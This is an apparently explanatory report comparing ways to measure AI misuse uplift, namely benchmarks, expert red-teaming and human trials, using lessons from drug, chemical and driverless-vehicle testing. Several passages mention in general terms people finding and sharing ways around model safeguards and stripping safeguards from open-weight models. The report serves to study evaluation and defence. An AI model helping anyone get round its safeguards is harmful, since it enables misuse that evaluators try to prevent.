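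Even those four do not agree well. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a U of 2.1, while the company's next card gave the same model a U of 1.5. That gap is twice the change that reversed a slope in the invented example. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that policymakers cannot combine studies that use different definitions, outcomes and methods of analysis. For a regression to be useful, researchers would first have to agree on a few standard tasks and repeat them on many models.

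Benchmarks would have to remain useful throughout the series of trials. If one became saturated, researchers could run a newer benchmark on the models from earlier trials, provided the developers had kept those models available.

The regression also has to extrapolate, because new models usually score higher than any model in the earlier trials. SecureBio notes that real-world effects can jump once a capability passes some threshold. A straight line fitted to weaker models would miss such a jump. Correlates of uplift are therefore the more practical method for now. A single trial can reveal many points of failure, but it supplies only one or a few data points for a regression.

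### When trial results expire

Critics object that human trials are out of date by the time they finish. Four frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that results for one model version may not transfer to another.

A reader commenting on SecureBio's essay gives a partial reply. If models only become more capable, a successor to a model that gave uplift will presumably give it too, and the question becomes whether the safeguards hold. The same reasoning does not apply to a null result, since a better model may give uplift where the old one did not. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that the 2025 trial's null result is becoming outdated in this way.

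A finding of uplift can still become inaccurate. A newer model may be better in general but worse at the task, and the people in the comparison group may also improve. Suppose the success rate was 5% without AI and 15% with it, and better search tools later raise these to 10% and 20%. AI still adds 10 percentage points, but U falls from 3 to 2, so the old trial's ratio no longer holds.

A null result may also be weaker evidence than it looks, even when it is new. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance how much uplift would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. A finding of "no significant difference" does not by itself rule out that much uplift, so it gives developers little reassurance even about the model tested.

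The objection is weaker when researchers use old trials for calibration. They fit a regression to pairs of benchmark scores and human results, and a pair from 2025 is still a valid record of what people achieved with a model at that level. The pair becomes misleading mainly if users change, for example if practice lets them get more out of a model with the same score. For periods when policymakers need constant evidence, METR suggests a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting new participants as new models appear. The trial would also need to keep recruiting a comparison group, so that researchers did not mistake changes in people's skills for changes in the models.

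### Releases that developers cannot reverse

Under METR's plan, developers may release a model based on its benchmark scores and learn from a trial months later that it is more dangerous than they thought. METR accepts this risk only on the assumption that developers can still tighten the safeguards. It does not accept the risk if the stakes between trials are too high or the next trial is too far off.

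Releasing a model is only partly reversible, even if it runs only on the developer's own servers. The developer can add safeguards to stop further help, but users keep what they have already learned. If a model comes out in February and the results of the next trial arrive in July, attackers may have had five months of help.

The assumption fails completely for open-weight models, because anyone can copy the published weights and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute finds these models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse" and sees less progress in protecting them than in protecting closed models.

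Developers of open-weight models therefore need the human evidence before release. They could run their own trial, or rely on an earlier trial of a closed model with similar or higher benchmark scores. Relying on an earlier trial would require them to test their own model after the kind of extra training an attacker might give it. It would also require open models to stay behind closed ones for long enough to complete a trial, and Transformer reports that the gap has narrowed considerably. If the gap fell below six months, a twice-yearly trial could come too late.

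## The case against a fixed order

Some researchers think surrogate tests and human trials measure different things, so developers should choose the test that suits the decision they face, and may need to run several at once. These researchers reject the assumption, shared by supporters of running surrogates first and supporters of anchoring, that a benchmark is a cheaper way to get the answer a human trial would give.

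### Different tests for different decisions

A benchmark shows what a model can do, red-teaming shows what an expert can get it to do, and a human trial shows what a particular group achieves with it in a particular setting. Making one of these tests bigger or better does not make it a substitute for the others. A benchmark with ten times as many questions still doesn't show what people achieve with the model. A trial with ten times as many novices gives a more precise average, but it may still miss a way around the model's safeguards that only an expert would find and could then share. Red-teamers may find that workaround, but finding it doesn't show how many people would achieve anything with it.

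| Decision | What the developer needs to know | Most direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an updated model needs a new safety review | Whether its abilities have grown since the last version | Benchmark |
| Whether a safety filter is ready | Whether a determined expert can get past it | Expert red-teaming |
| Whether to give beginners unrestricted access | Whether beginners achieve more with the model than without it | Human trial |

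The argument is strongest for narrow decisions like these and weaker when a developer has to decide whether to release a model at all. All three tests then provide evidence on the same question, how much harm the release would do, but some do so more directly than others. SecureBio's hierarchy of evidence ranks them for that purpose.

Running the tests together also saves less time than it might seem to. Suppose benchmarks take one week, red-teaming three weeks and a trial 26 weeks. Running them together takes 26 weeks instead of 30, but the developer pays for a trial even when the benchmark results would have made it unnecessary. The expected waste is small for a leading model, because its benchmark scores would rarely lead anyone to cancel the trial.

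### What people who run trials report

Paskov and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025. They approached 53 people with experience of uplift trials, and 16 agreed to take part. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomized trials, with a median of 110 participants. Six studies concerned biology, and seven examined worst-case misuse. The interviewees described nine kinds of problem, which fall into four stages.

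| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Design | The tasks cover only some routes to harm and may be unrealistic. Ordinary software now contains AI, so it is unclear what the comparison group should use. |
| Recruitment | Researchers cannot recruit attackers, and specialists are expensive. Participants differ in their skill with AI, and that skill changes over time. |
| Running the trial | The provider may change the model partway through. People in the comparison group may use AI secretly or learn from those who have it. Participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how they do. |
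| Reporting | Commercial and security secrecy hides how researchers ran the trial. The results may not carry over to other models or later dates. |

Paskov and colleagues consider the changing model the only one of these problems that is specific to language models. An interviewee who was preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that the model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name had not changed, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If a change like this reaches every participant at once, the trial still measures the effect of the changing product, but not the effect of one fixed model.

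Solving one problem can make another worse. A long trial in ordinary workplaces is realistic, but it gives the comparison group more chances to start using AI. A short laboratory task prevents this but may bear little resemblance to how people use a model in practice.

Because of these problems, Paskov and colleagues think a trial can show only how much one model helped one group with one task at one time. Finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on others. One interviewee complained that people confuse how well users can do with a model today and how well they would do after several more years of practice. Someone deciding whether to release a model often needs to know the latter, which a trial alone cannot show. Paskov and colleagues therefore want policymakers to rely on several studies with complementary designs, and to add forecasts and scenario analysis where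 events move too fast for trials.

These warnings are somewhat credible because the interviewees were criticising their own method. But they had been chosen for their work on trials, and only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews are much weaker evidence about the merits of benchmarks and red-teaming. The advice to combine studies also doesn't settle which to fund first. One suggestion even implies an order, since researchers would use AI agents to try out a trial's tasks before any volunteers arrive, though Paskov and colleagues accept such agents only as a complement to human participants.

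### Describing how people use AI

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot study by Romero-Severson and three colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task. Five had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. Everyone could try twice.

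| Result | Internet only | With AI | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Finished, and a chemical analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

U ranges from 1.3 to 3 depending on which result counts as success, and none of the three figures is reliable with so few people. Four people finished on the first attempt. If AI had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates do not measure what beginners could do alone.

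Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should not be built around testing a single hypothesis. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather record the mistakes people make in each segment of a task, and give observations of how people use the model as much weight as the numbers. In their own study, five of the six failed first attempts went wrong on the second day, which an overall success rate would not show.

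Some of the most useful observations came from early volunteers who used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. They found it distracting, and its instructions often mentioned a red button that the equipment did not have. ChatGPT o1 seemed to fix the second problem, but users found its answers too long. The researchers used details like these, which a success rate would not capture, to suggest a possible safeguard in which models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

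However, description cannot replace a comparison. Beginners make mistakes with or without AI, so a list of mistakes from the AI group does not show which ones the AI caused. Observing rare events also takes many people. The researchers suggest that if an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, the AI group should have at least 100 people, enough to notice uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such case, and a 95% chance would take about 300 people.

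The researchers' further defence, that nobody currently uses these studies for "go/no-go" decisions, is doubtful because Anthropic had already used small uplift trials, along with other tests, in deciding to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Such a decision needs an estimate of the effect and its uncertainty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a compromise that puts effect sizes and confidence intervals ahead of a verdict of "significant" or "not significant", but sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05.

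Romero-Severson and colleagues end up close to the anchoring view. They recommend building benchmarks from the results of large trials, as SecureBio does with its correlates of uplift.

### How researchers choose their methods

If the problem should determine the method, researchers should prefer different methods for different risks. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers do, but that their preferences also depend on their training. The study surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The survey described four risks: coding assistants eroding programmers' skills, AI weakening less common languages, biased AI tools influencing courts, medicine and hiring, and misaligned AI causing human extinction. For each risk, participants rated how useful it would be to use methods that involve people, such as testing a feature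 with users, and methods that do not, such as an automated benchmark.

The table shows how many points apart the two ratings are on a five-point scale, calculated from the coefficients of Bo and colleagues' statistical model. A positive number means a preference for human methods. "Sociotechnical" researchers come from fields such as psychology and social science, while "technical" researchers work on subjects such as training and testing models.

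| Risk | Sociotechnical | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (high risk, current) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Human extinction (high risk, future) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Skill erosion (low risk, current) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Loss of languages (low risk, future) | 0.03 | −0.29 |

Both groups preferred human methods most strongly for a serious harm that is already happening. Technical researchers were about a third of a point less favourable to human methods than sociotechnical researchers. Governance researchers fell in between, but the difference between them and sociotechnical researchers was not statistically significant.

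Some interviewees doubted the quality of human research, mentioning badly controlled trials and models that change too often to test with people. Unfamiliarity was also a barrier, especially for technical researchers, who rated uncertainty about how to do human studies at 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.87 for sociotechnical researchers. A team that is free to choose any test may therefore choose one because it is familiar.

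The ratings are opinions about usefulness, so they are not evidence that one method predicts harm better than another. None of the four risks was uplift or persuasion, and "human methods" covered much more than trials. For human extinction, they included working with expert red-teamers and interviewing teams that had deployed powerful systems. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and they think sceptics of human research may be underrepresented.

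Money and time also limit the choice. Participants in every discipline valued human research more than they practised it, and they ranked lack of time and lack of funding as the biggest barriers. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a human study that would have cost $300,000.

### The reply from supporters of an order

Supporters of a fixed order reply that if the choice of test is supposed to depend on the decision at hand, in practice developers will make that choice, and they benefit from results that make their models look safe. A policy manager whom Bo and colleagues interviewed similarly complained that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business interest in making their models seem robust.

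Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of four independent tests. If the developer runs all four and publishes only a favourable result, there is a 59% chance that it will have one to publish. If the model must pass all four, its chance of doing so is 0.16%. Real tests overlap, so the true figures would be less extreme.

In this example the order of the tests makes no difference. The public's protection comes from a rule, set in advance, about which tests count and how to combine their results. Without such a rule, a fixed order would leave developers free to pick an easy benchmark for the first stage or to move the threshold afterwards. Developers could meet the objection by committing publicly to their tests and passing scores before they see any results, whether or not they rank the tests.

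The objection about money is harder to answer. A team with $2 million could repeat Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial and do little else. A report from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, recommends a tiered strategy that reserves the more rigorous and costly tests for some models. Opponents of a fixed order can accept that one test must come first but deny that it should always be the same one. A benchmark makes sense as the first expense for a small model that may well fail it. But a leading model is almost certain to score high, so another benchmark result would change nothing and the money would be better spent on a trial.

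### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has partly adopted each approach. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to developers' duties under the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers models that could pose "systemic" risks. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers must run state-of-the-art evaluations for each risk, using methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* also mentions adversarial testing and simulations. Both sources list the methods without ranking them.

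The Code does set an order for how thorough the testing must be. Developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by measures such as time, computing power used in training, or the number of people with access. Depending on the results, they then broaden or deepen the assessment. Even if the results are good, they must complete a full assessment at least once before putting the model on the market.

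The Code partly accommodates the rule-out argument. Developers may use a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk, and they need not repeat earlier assessments that still apply. They also still largely choose their own methods, which worries supporters of a fixed order, although they must report what they did to the EU's AI Office. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that developers may also show that they comply with the Act without following the Code. It adds that the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, seeking access to models or recalling them.

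## How drugs, chemicals and automated vehicles are tested in stages

Drug companies, chemical companies and carmakers also rely on surrogate tests, and their regulators have had longer to decide what a good result allows. After good results, a drug company may give volunteers a small first dose, and a chemical company can sometimes classify a substance without new tests on people or animals. A carmaker may use simulation results as evidence only if it also shows that the simulation is accurate.

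### Drugs

Drug testing moves from laboratory work through three phases of human trials. The table follows the outline in *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* and adds the usual conditions for moving to the next stage.

| Stage | Tested on | What it decides | What opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Cells, tissues and animals | Whether people can safely take a first dose, and how large it should be | Permission from a regulator and an ethics committee |
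| Phase 1 | A few people, usually healthy volunteers | Which doses people tolerate | A range of tolerable doses |
| Phase 2 | Small groups of patients | Whether the drug seems to work, and at what dose | Signs of benefit at an acceptable dose |
| Phase 3 | Larger groups of patients | Whether the benefits outweigh the harms | A regulator's approval to sell the drug |

Even phase 3 trials sometimes measure a substitute for the outcome patients care about, such as tumour size instead of survival.

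About 10% of the drugs that enter phase 1 are approved, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts historical success rates at 40–65% in phase 1 and about 40% in phase 2. In the dataset of individual trials that *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction* uses, 56% of phase 1 trials, 50% of phase 2 trials and 68% of phase 3 trials succeeded. The product of these rates, 19%, is not a drug's chance of approval, because one drug may go through several trials in the same phase.

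Drugs that do well at one stage may do no better than average at the next. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that, in a small sample, drugs discovered with AI have passed phase 1 at a rate of 80–90%, well above the historical average, but have passed phase 2 at the usual rate of about 40%. A likely reason is that phase 1 mostly tests whether a drug is safe and how the body handles it, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients.

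All these rates describe drugs that had already passed preclinical tests. Companies rarely find out how many of the drugs they abandoned would have worked in people, so they know far more about the false positives of preclinical tests than about the false negatives.

The step from animals to people needs the most care with dosing. Companies traditionally start from the highest dose that caused no harm in animals, known as the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), and calculate:

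first human dose = NOAEL ÷ species conversion factor ÷ safety factor

The conversion factor, which adjusts for differences in body size, is about 3.1 for the monkeys companies use most often. The safety factor is usually at least 10, in case people are more sensitive than the animals.

### The TGN1412 trial

In 2006 this method failed badly in a London trial of TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero was developing for rheumatoid arthritis and a type of leukaemia. TGN1412 attached to CD28, a molecule on immune cells called T cells, and could activate those cells largely without the other signal they normally need. In rodents, similar antibodies mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system.

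TeGenero then tested the antibody in rhesus and cynomolgus monkeys, because it attached to their CD28 about as strongly as to human CD28. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that the monkeys tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) every week for four weeks. Levels of some cytokines, the chemical messengers that drive inflammation, rose moderately, but the animals showed no sign of illness.

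The monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg, so the usual calculation would have allowed a first human dose of 50 ÷ 3.1 ÷ 10, or about 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg/kg, 16 times smaller than that and 500 times smaller than the monkeys' dose.

The UK's medicines regulator (the MHRA) and a local ethics committee reviewed the plan and approved the trial. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) describes what they knew. In November 2005 the Academy of Medical Sciences had warned that a drug can be so specific to its human target that it has little effect in the animals used for safety tests. An immunologist wrote to the committee, on TeGenero's headed paper, that the risk of a dangerous flood of cytokines was low but that nobody could completely exclude it. The committee asked about the volunteers' payments and health screening,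 but not about the plan to dose eight people within two hours.

The TGN1412 trial began at 8 a.m. on 13 March 2006 in a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital. Six healthy men had all received the drug by 9 a.m., and two others received a placebo. Symptoms began one to two hours after dosing, according to the Royal Statistical Society, though Attarwala puts them within minutes and reports that the first man was already ill when the last received his infusion. By midnight all six needed intensive care. At least four had multiple organ failure. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that all six survived, but some had permanent injuries. If the researchers had waited a few hours after dosing the first man, they would probably have harmed only him.

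Scientists needed six years to work out why the animal tests had been misleading. The cytokines came mainly from CD4+ effector memory T cells, which react quickly to threats the body has met before. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that these cells carry CD28 in people but not in the monkeys, so the antibody could not attach to them in the monkeys. TeGenero had checked that the target molecule was similar in monkeys and people, but not that the same cells carried it. This may not be the whole explanation, since *Living in LALA land?* argues that researchers also underestimated the role of Fc receptors, which hold the other end of the antibody.

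The rodent tests were misleading for another reason. Laboratory mice live in very clean conditions, so their immune systems have had little exposure to infection. *Identification of Novel Modalities Through Bibliometric Analysis* describes a later study in which mice with wild-mouse microbes responded much as people had, while ordinary laboratory mice again did not. A better animal test was possible, but researchers learned what it required only after the human trial had gone wrong.

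A larger safety factor would have helped only by luck, because it would have been applied to a figure from animals that lacked the dangerous reaction. A different calculation starts from the receptor that the antibody binds in humans. The share of receptors occupied is roughly C ÷ (C + K), where C is the antibody's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. For a 70 kg man, the first dose of TGN1412, 0.1 mg/kg, is 7 mg. In about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, C is then about 19 nanomoles per litre. K was about 1.9 nanomoles per litre, so the first dose would have occupied about 91% of the receptors. Occupying only 10% would have required a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg, roughly ninety times smaller.

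European regulators wrote this approach into a guideline in 2007 and revised the guideline in 2017. Under the guideline, companies should estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, and use the lowest of their estimates as the starting dose unless they can justify a higher one. Russian researchers later resumed testing TGN1412 in volunteers at a thousandth of the London dose and did not see the same reaction.

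The other main change concerned timing. A UK government expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff recommended that researchers in similar trials give the first dose to one person and wait long enough for any reaction to appear, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. The group's final report, summarised in PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*, also called for companies to share safety information and for regulators to have access to independent experts. The Royal Statistical Society wanted companies to justify the dose and the waiting time with numbers, and to state in advance how many bad reactions they expected.

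Waiting a few hours does not reveal harm that takes months to appear. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that animals tolerated at a hundred times the human dose. A pilot study in 43 patients, who took it for two or four weeks, also showed no liver damage at first examination. In a longer trial, a patient fell ill in the thirteenth week. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage and five of them died. Researchers later gave the drug to infected woodchucks for longer and saw similar harm from about the twelfth week, which suggests that the earlier animal tests and the first human study had both been too short.

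Failures like these are one reason regulators now want fewer animal tests. In 2022 the US Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests before human trials. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out animal tests for many drugs, starting with antibodies, the class that includes TGN1412. Companies may instead use human cells, small artificial organs on chips, or computer models, which regulators call new approach methodologies. These methods can also mislead. TGN1412 had passed tests on human white blood cells before the trial, and laboratories reproduced the flood of cytokines only after they fixed the antibody to a surface instead of leaving it loose in the liquid.

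### Chemicals

Chemical regulators have gone further in replacing animal tests, and have checked the replacements against human results. Their most developed example is skin sensitisation, in which a chemical makes someone allergic to it. The usual animal test measures how fast immune cells multiply in mice after researchers put the chemical on the animals' ears. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries, sets out alternatives called defined approaches in its *Guideline No. 497*. Each combines the results of several non-animal tests using a fixed rule, so anyone with the same results reaches the same conclusion.

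The simplest rule is "2 out of 3". It uses three tests, one for each of three successive steps in the development of an allergy: the chemical binding to proteins, activating skin cells, and activating immune cells. The chemical counts as a sensitiser if two tests are positive, and does not if two are negative.

Results close to a test's threshold do not count as votes. The protein-binding test, for example, has a threshold of 6.38%, and results between 4.95% and 8.32% are borderline. A chemical might score 7% on this test, clearly positive on the skin-cell test and clearly negative on the immune-cell test. It would then have one vote each way, so the result would be inconclusive and the company would need more evidence. Regulators can also choose a more cautious version of the rule that counts borderline positives as positive, which would classify this chemical as a sensitiser.

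Experts then had to find out how well the rule predicted human reactions. OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) describes how they gathered 2,277 results from human patch tests, going back to the late 1950s. About 73% of the usable results could not by themselves show whether a chemical was a sensitiser, mainly because researchers had tested only one dose. The experts could use human data to firmly classify only 66 of the 196 chemicals they wanted as references, 55 as sensitisers and 11 as non-sensitisers.

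| Method, compared with human results | Sensitisers identified | Non-sensitisers identified | Average of the two | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse test | 94% | 22% | 58% | 56 |
| Protein-binding test alone | 82% | 82% | 82% | 65 |
| 2 out of 3, every chemical | 83% | 82% | 83% | 65 |
| 2 out of 3, conclusive results only | 89% | 88% | 88% | 55 |

The 2 out of 3 rule clearly outperformed the mouse test, which gave a false alarm for most harmless chemicals. But there were only 11 non-sensitisers, so one more mistake would lower the share the rule classified correctly from 82% to 73%. There is also little evidence in the human data that three tests are much better than one. When the rule had to classify every chemical, it did barely better than the protein-binding test alone. Leaving out borderline results improved both, raising the protein-binding test's average to 86%.

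The new cell tests seemed to miss many oily chemicals that the mouse test had flagged. Human results showed that most of the mouse test's false alarms were for oily chemicals, so the cell tests may have been right about many of the chemicals they seemed to miss. Without the human data, the experts might have blamed the cell tests for the mouse test's mistakes. The finding is tentative because only 12 oily chemicals had usable human data.

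Two other defined approaches add computer predictions to the laboratory tests. They agreed with the mouse test on oily chemicals more often, which the OECD attributes to the software being trained partly on mouse data. When checked against human data, the first approach correctly identified 93% of sensitisers but only 55% of non-sensitisers, so it may also reproduce some of the mouse test's errors.

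Newer approaches estimate how much of a chemical is dangerous instead of giving a yes or no. The OECD (2025) added a statistical model that combines several tests to estimate the dose regulators use as a starting point for calculating a safe exposure. In 2026 it added one based on regression, the method that Vaccaro and colleagues propose for predicting uplift from benchmark scores. Toxicologists could check such a model against decades of human and animal results, far more than researchers yet have for AI uplift.

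### Automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless vehicles. A driverless system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Carmakers can hardly prove this by road testing alone. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a driverless car's rate is no higher, a carmaker would have to drive it about 300 million miles without a fatal accident, and could have to start again after a major software change.

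The UN's approach to testing automated vehicles combines several kinds of evidence, which the UN calls pillars. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* lists them, along with a shared catalogue of traffic scenarios. The BRAKE Report's *New Assessment and Testing Methodology for Vehicle Type Approval (3 of 3)* explains the purpose of the track and road tests.

| Pillar | What it contributes |
|---|---|
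| Simulation | Covers many scenarios, including ones too rare or dangerous to stage |
| Track tests | Check the hardest and most dangerous scenarios with a real vehicle, and check the simulation |
| Road tests | Show how the vehicle copes with ordinary traffic, and that the maker has not tuned it to known scenarios |
| Audit | Examines how the maker manages safety and its argument that the vehicle is safe |
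| Monitoring in use | Finds problems that appear only after the vehicle is on sale |

The pillars are not a strict sequence. Simulation helps testers choose scenarios for the track, and track results can show that the simulation is wrong. If a simulated car stops two metres short of a pedestrian and the real car stops half a metre short, the maker has to explain the difference before anyone relies on the simulation for similar scenarios. Incidents on the road can supply new scenarios for both simulation and track tests.

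WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Under UN guidelines, assessors examine what a simulation can do, how closely it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and code are sound, how much skill its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a collection of the forum's documents, includes a late amendment that would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. A simulation that matches track results in ten scenarios may still be inaccurate in an eleventh that differs in some important way.

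The rules set few fixed pass marks and rely more on audits of the maker's safety management, on its written safety case and on monitoring after sale. This suits a product that changes through software updates, but it leaves more to the assessors' judgement. It is too early to tell how well the rules work. On 8 July 2026, Connected Automated Driving expected them to take effect in about a month, while a UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027.

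### Clinical AI and computer models of medical devices

Medical AI needs a stage that drugs do not, because its effect depends on what doctors do with its advice. Developers usually start by testing a system on stored patient records. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline from an international group of experts, covers the stage that should come next, a small study in which clinicians use the system with real patients. Large trials then compare care with and without the system.

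In the small study, researchers report how often clinicians agreed with the system, how easily they learned to use it, what errors occurred and whether anyone changed the software during the study. The researchers are looking for problems that would spoil a large trial or harm people in it, and do not try to prove that patients benefit. DECIDE-AI is only a guide to reporting, so it does not set a score that a system must reach before a large trial can begin.

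The same kind of stage would suit uplift trials. Hong and colleagues might have learned from a small preliminary study that novices struggled to get good answers from the models. They could then have decided whether to train the participants in their full trial.

V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), covers computer models that companies use as evidence about medical devices. The proof a company needs depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do, so the standard sets no single level of accuracy.

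A company might use a computer model to estimate how much a pump damages blood cells. If the pump supports patients for a few hours during surgery and the company also has laboratory measurements, a rough check of the model may be enough. If the pump will support patients for months and the model is the main evidence that it is safe, the company must compare the model much more closely with physical experiments under conditions like those in the body, even if the software is identical. In January 2025, the FDA applied the same two considerations, how much a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do, in draft guidance on AI models that companies use to support applications for new drugs.

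V&V 40 gives a reason to demand different amounts of proof for the same benchmark, depending on how it is used. A developer needs little evidence that the scores predict uplift if it uses them only to choose which of five models to study first. It needs a great deal if the scores are its sole reason for publishing a model's weights, because no other evidence supports the decision and nobody can reverse the release.

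### What carries over to AI

AI developers could adopt some of these practices with little change. They could treat scores near a threshold as inconclusive, as the OECD does. They could ask for evidence that a simulated user behaves like a person in the setting they care about, as the UN does for simulated traffic. The mouse test also shows the risk of checking one surrogate only against another, such as accepting a new automated grader because it agrees with an old one.

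The order of testing drugs carries over less well to AI, because a drug that wrongly appears safe in animal tests is next tested in a few people under medical supervision, while an AI model that wrongly appears safe on a benchmark may be released to millions. Surrogate tests for AI would therefore have to be more reliable than animal tests to give the same protection, unless developers also began with a small, closely watched release. And if developers run human trials only on high-scoring models, they will rarely discover that a low-scoring model was dangerous.

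AI products also change much faster. A drug is still the same molecule after ten years of trials, and a patch test from the 1960s is still evidence about the chemical. Developers may release several successors to an AI model before a trial of it ends. Driverless vehicles are the closest comparison because their makers also update the software. Under the UN rules, evidence collection therefore continues after approval.

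Monitoring works less well against misuse, however. A crash is usually visible and the car's records help explain it, but someone who uses a model to plan an attack tries to hide it, and may have moved to another model by the time the developer notices. People also look for ways around safeguards, which does not happen with chemicals or ordinary traffic. A test that covers every known method of misuse may miss one that people share a month later, so developers have to repeat expert red-teaming even when the model has not changed.

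Few governments can make AI developers wait for permission to release a model. The European Commission can order a model's recall, but developers do not need its approval beforehand. By contrast, TeGenero could not give anyone TGN1412 until the MHRA had authorised the trial, and the MHRA suspended that authorisation the day after the six men fell ill. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, an authority can refuse to approve a driverless car. Permission does not guarantee safety, as the TGN1412 trial showed, but an authority that can refuse it can insist on the next test.

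## When a surrogate can be trusted to predict the outcome that matters

TeGenero's monkey tests failed to predict how people would react, while the OECD's skin tests predicted human reactions fairly well. Since the 1980s, medical statisticians have developed ways to tell reliable surrogates from misleading ones. They have found that a surrogate can correlate with the outcome people care about and still mislead researchers about whether a treatment helps.

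In medicine, a surrogate endpoint replaces a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. Trials often measure blood pressure instead of strokes, for example. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) report in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* that between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition of a surrogate.

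### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die of heart problems. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect them to save lives. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes how regulators approved such drugs partly because suppressing extra beats was a plausible surrogate, before anyone had shown that the drugs prevented deaths.

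The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested whether it did. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Before assigning anyone to a group, the researchers tried the drugs on each patient and kept only the patients whose extra beats were suppressed. About 75% of the first 2,309 recruits met this condition. So the surrogate had already improved in everyone who went on to receive a drug.

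The researchers stopped testing both drugs early, after following patients for ten months on average. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final death totals, which the table divides by cause.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

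The drugs caused about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, mostly from the kind of rhythm problem they were meant to prevent. The extra beats were probably in part a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the damage. The drugs also seem to have triggered fatal rhythms. The researchers could not have discovered this harm by counting extra beats, however precisely.

### The surrogate paradox

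Statisticians call this result the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives a formal definition, in which Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome (S no longer means the synergy ratio). ACE is the average causal effect of one thing on another:

ACE(Z→S) > 0 and ACE(S→Y) > 0, but ACE(Z→Y) < 0

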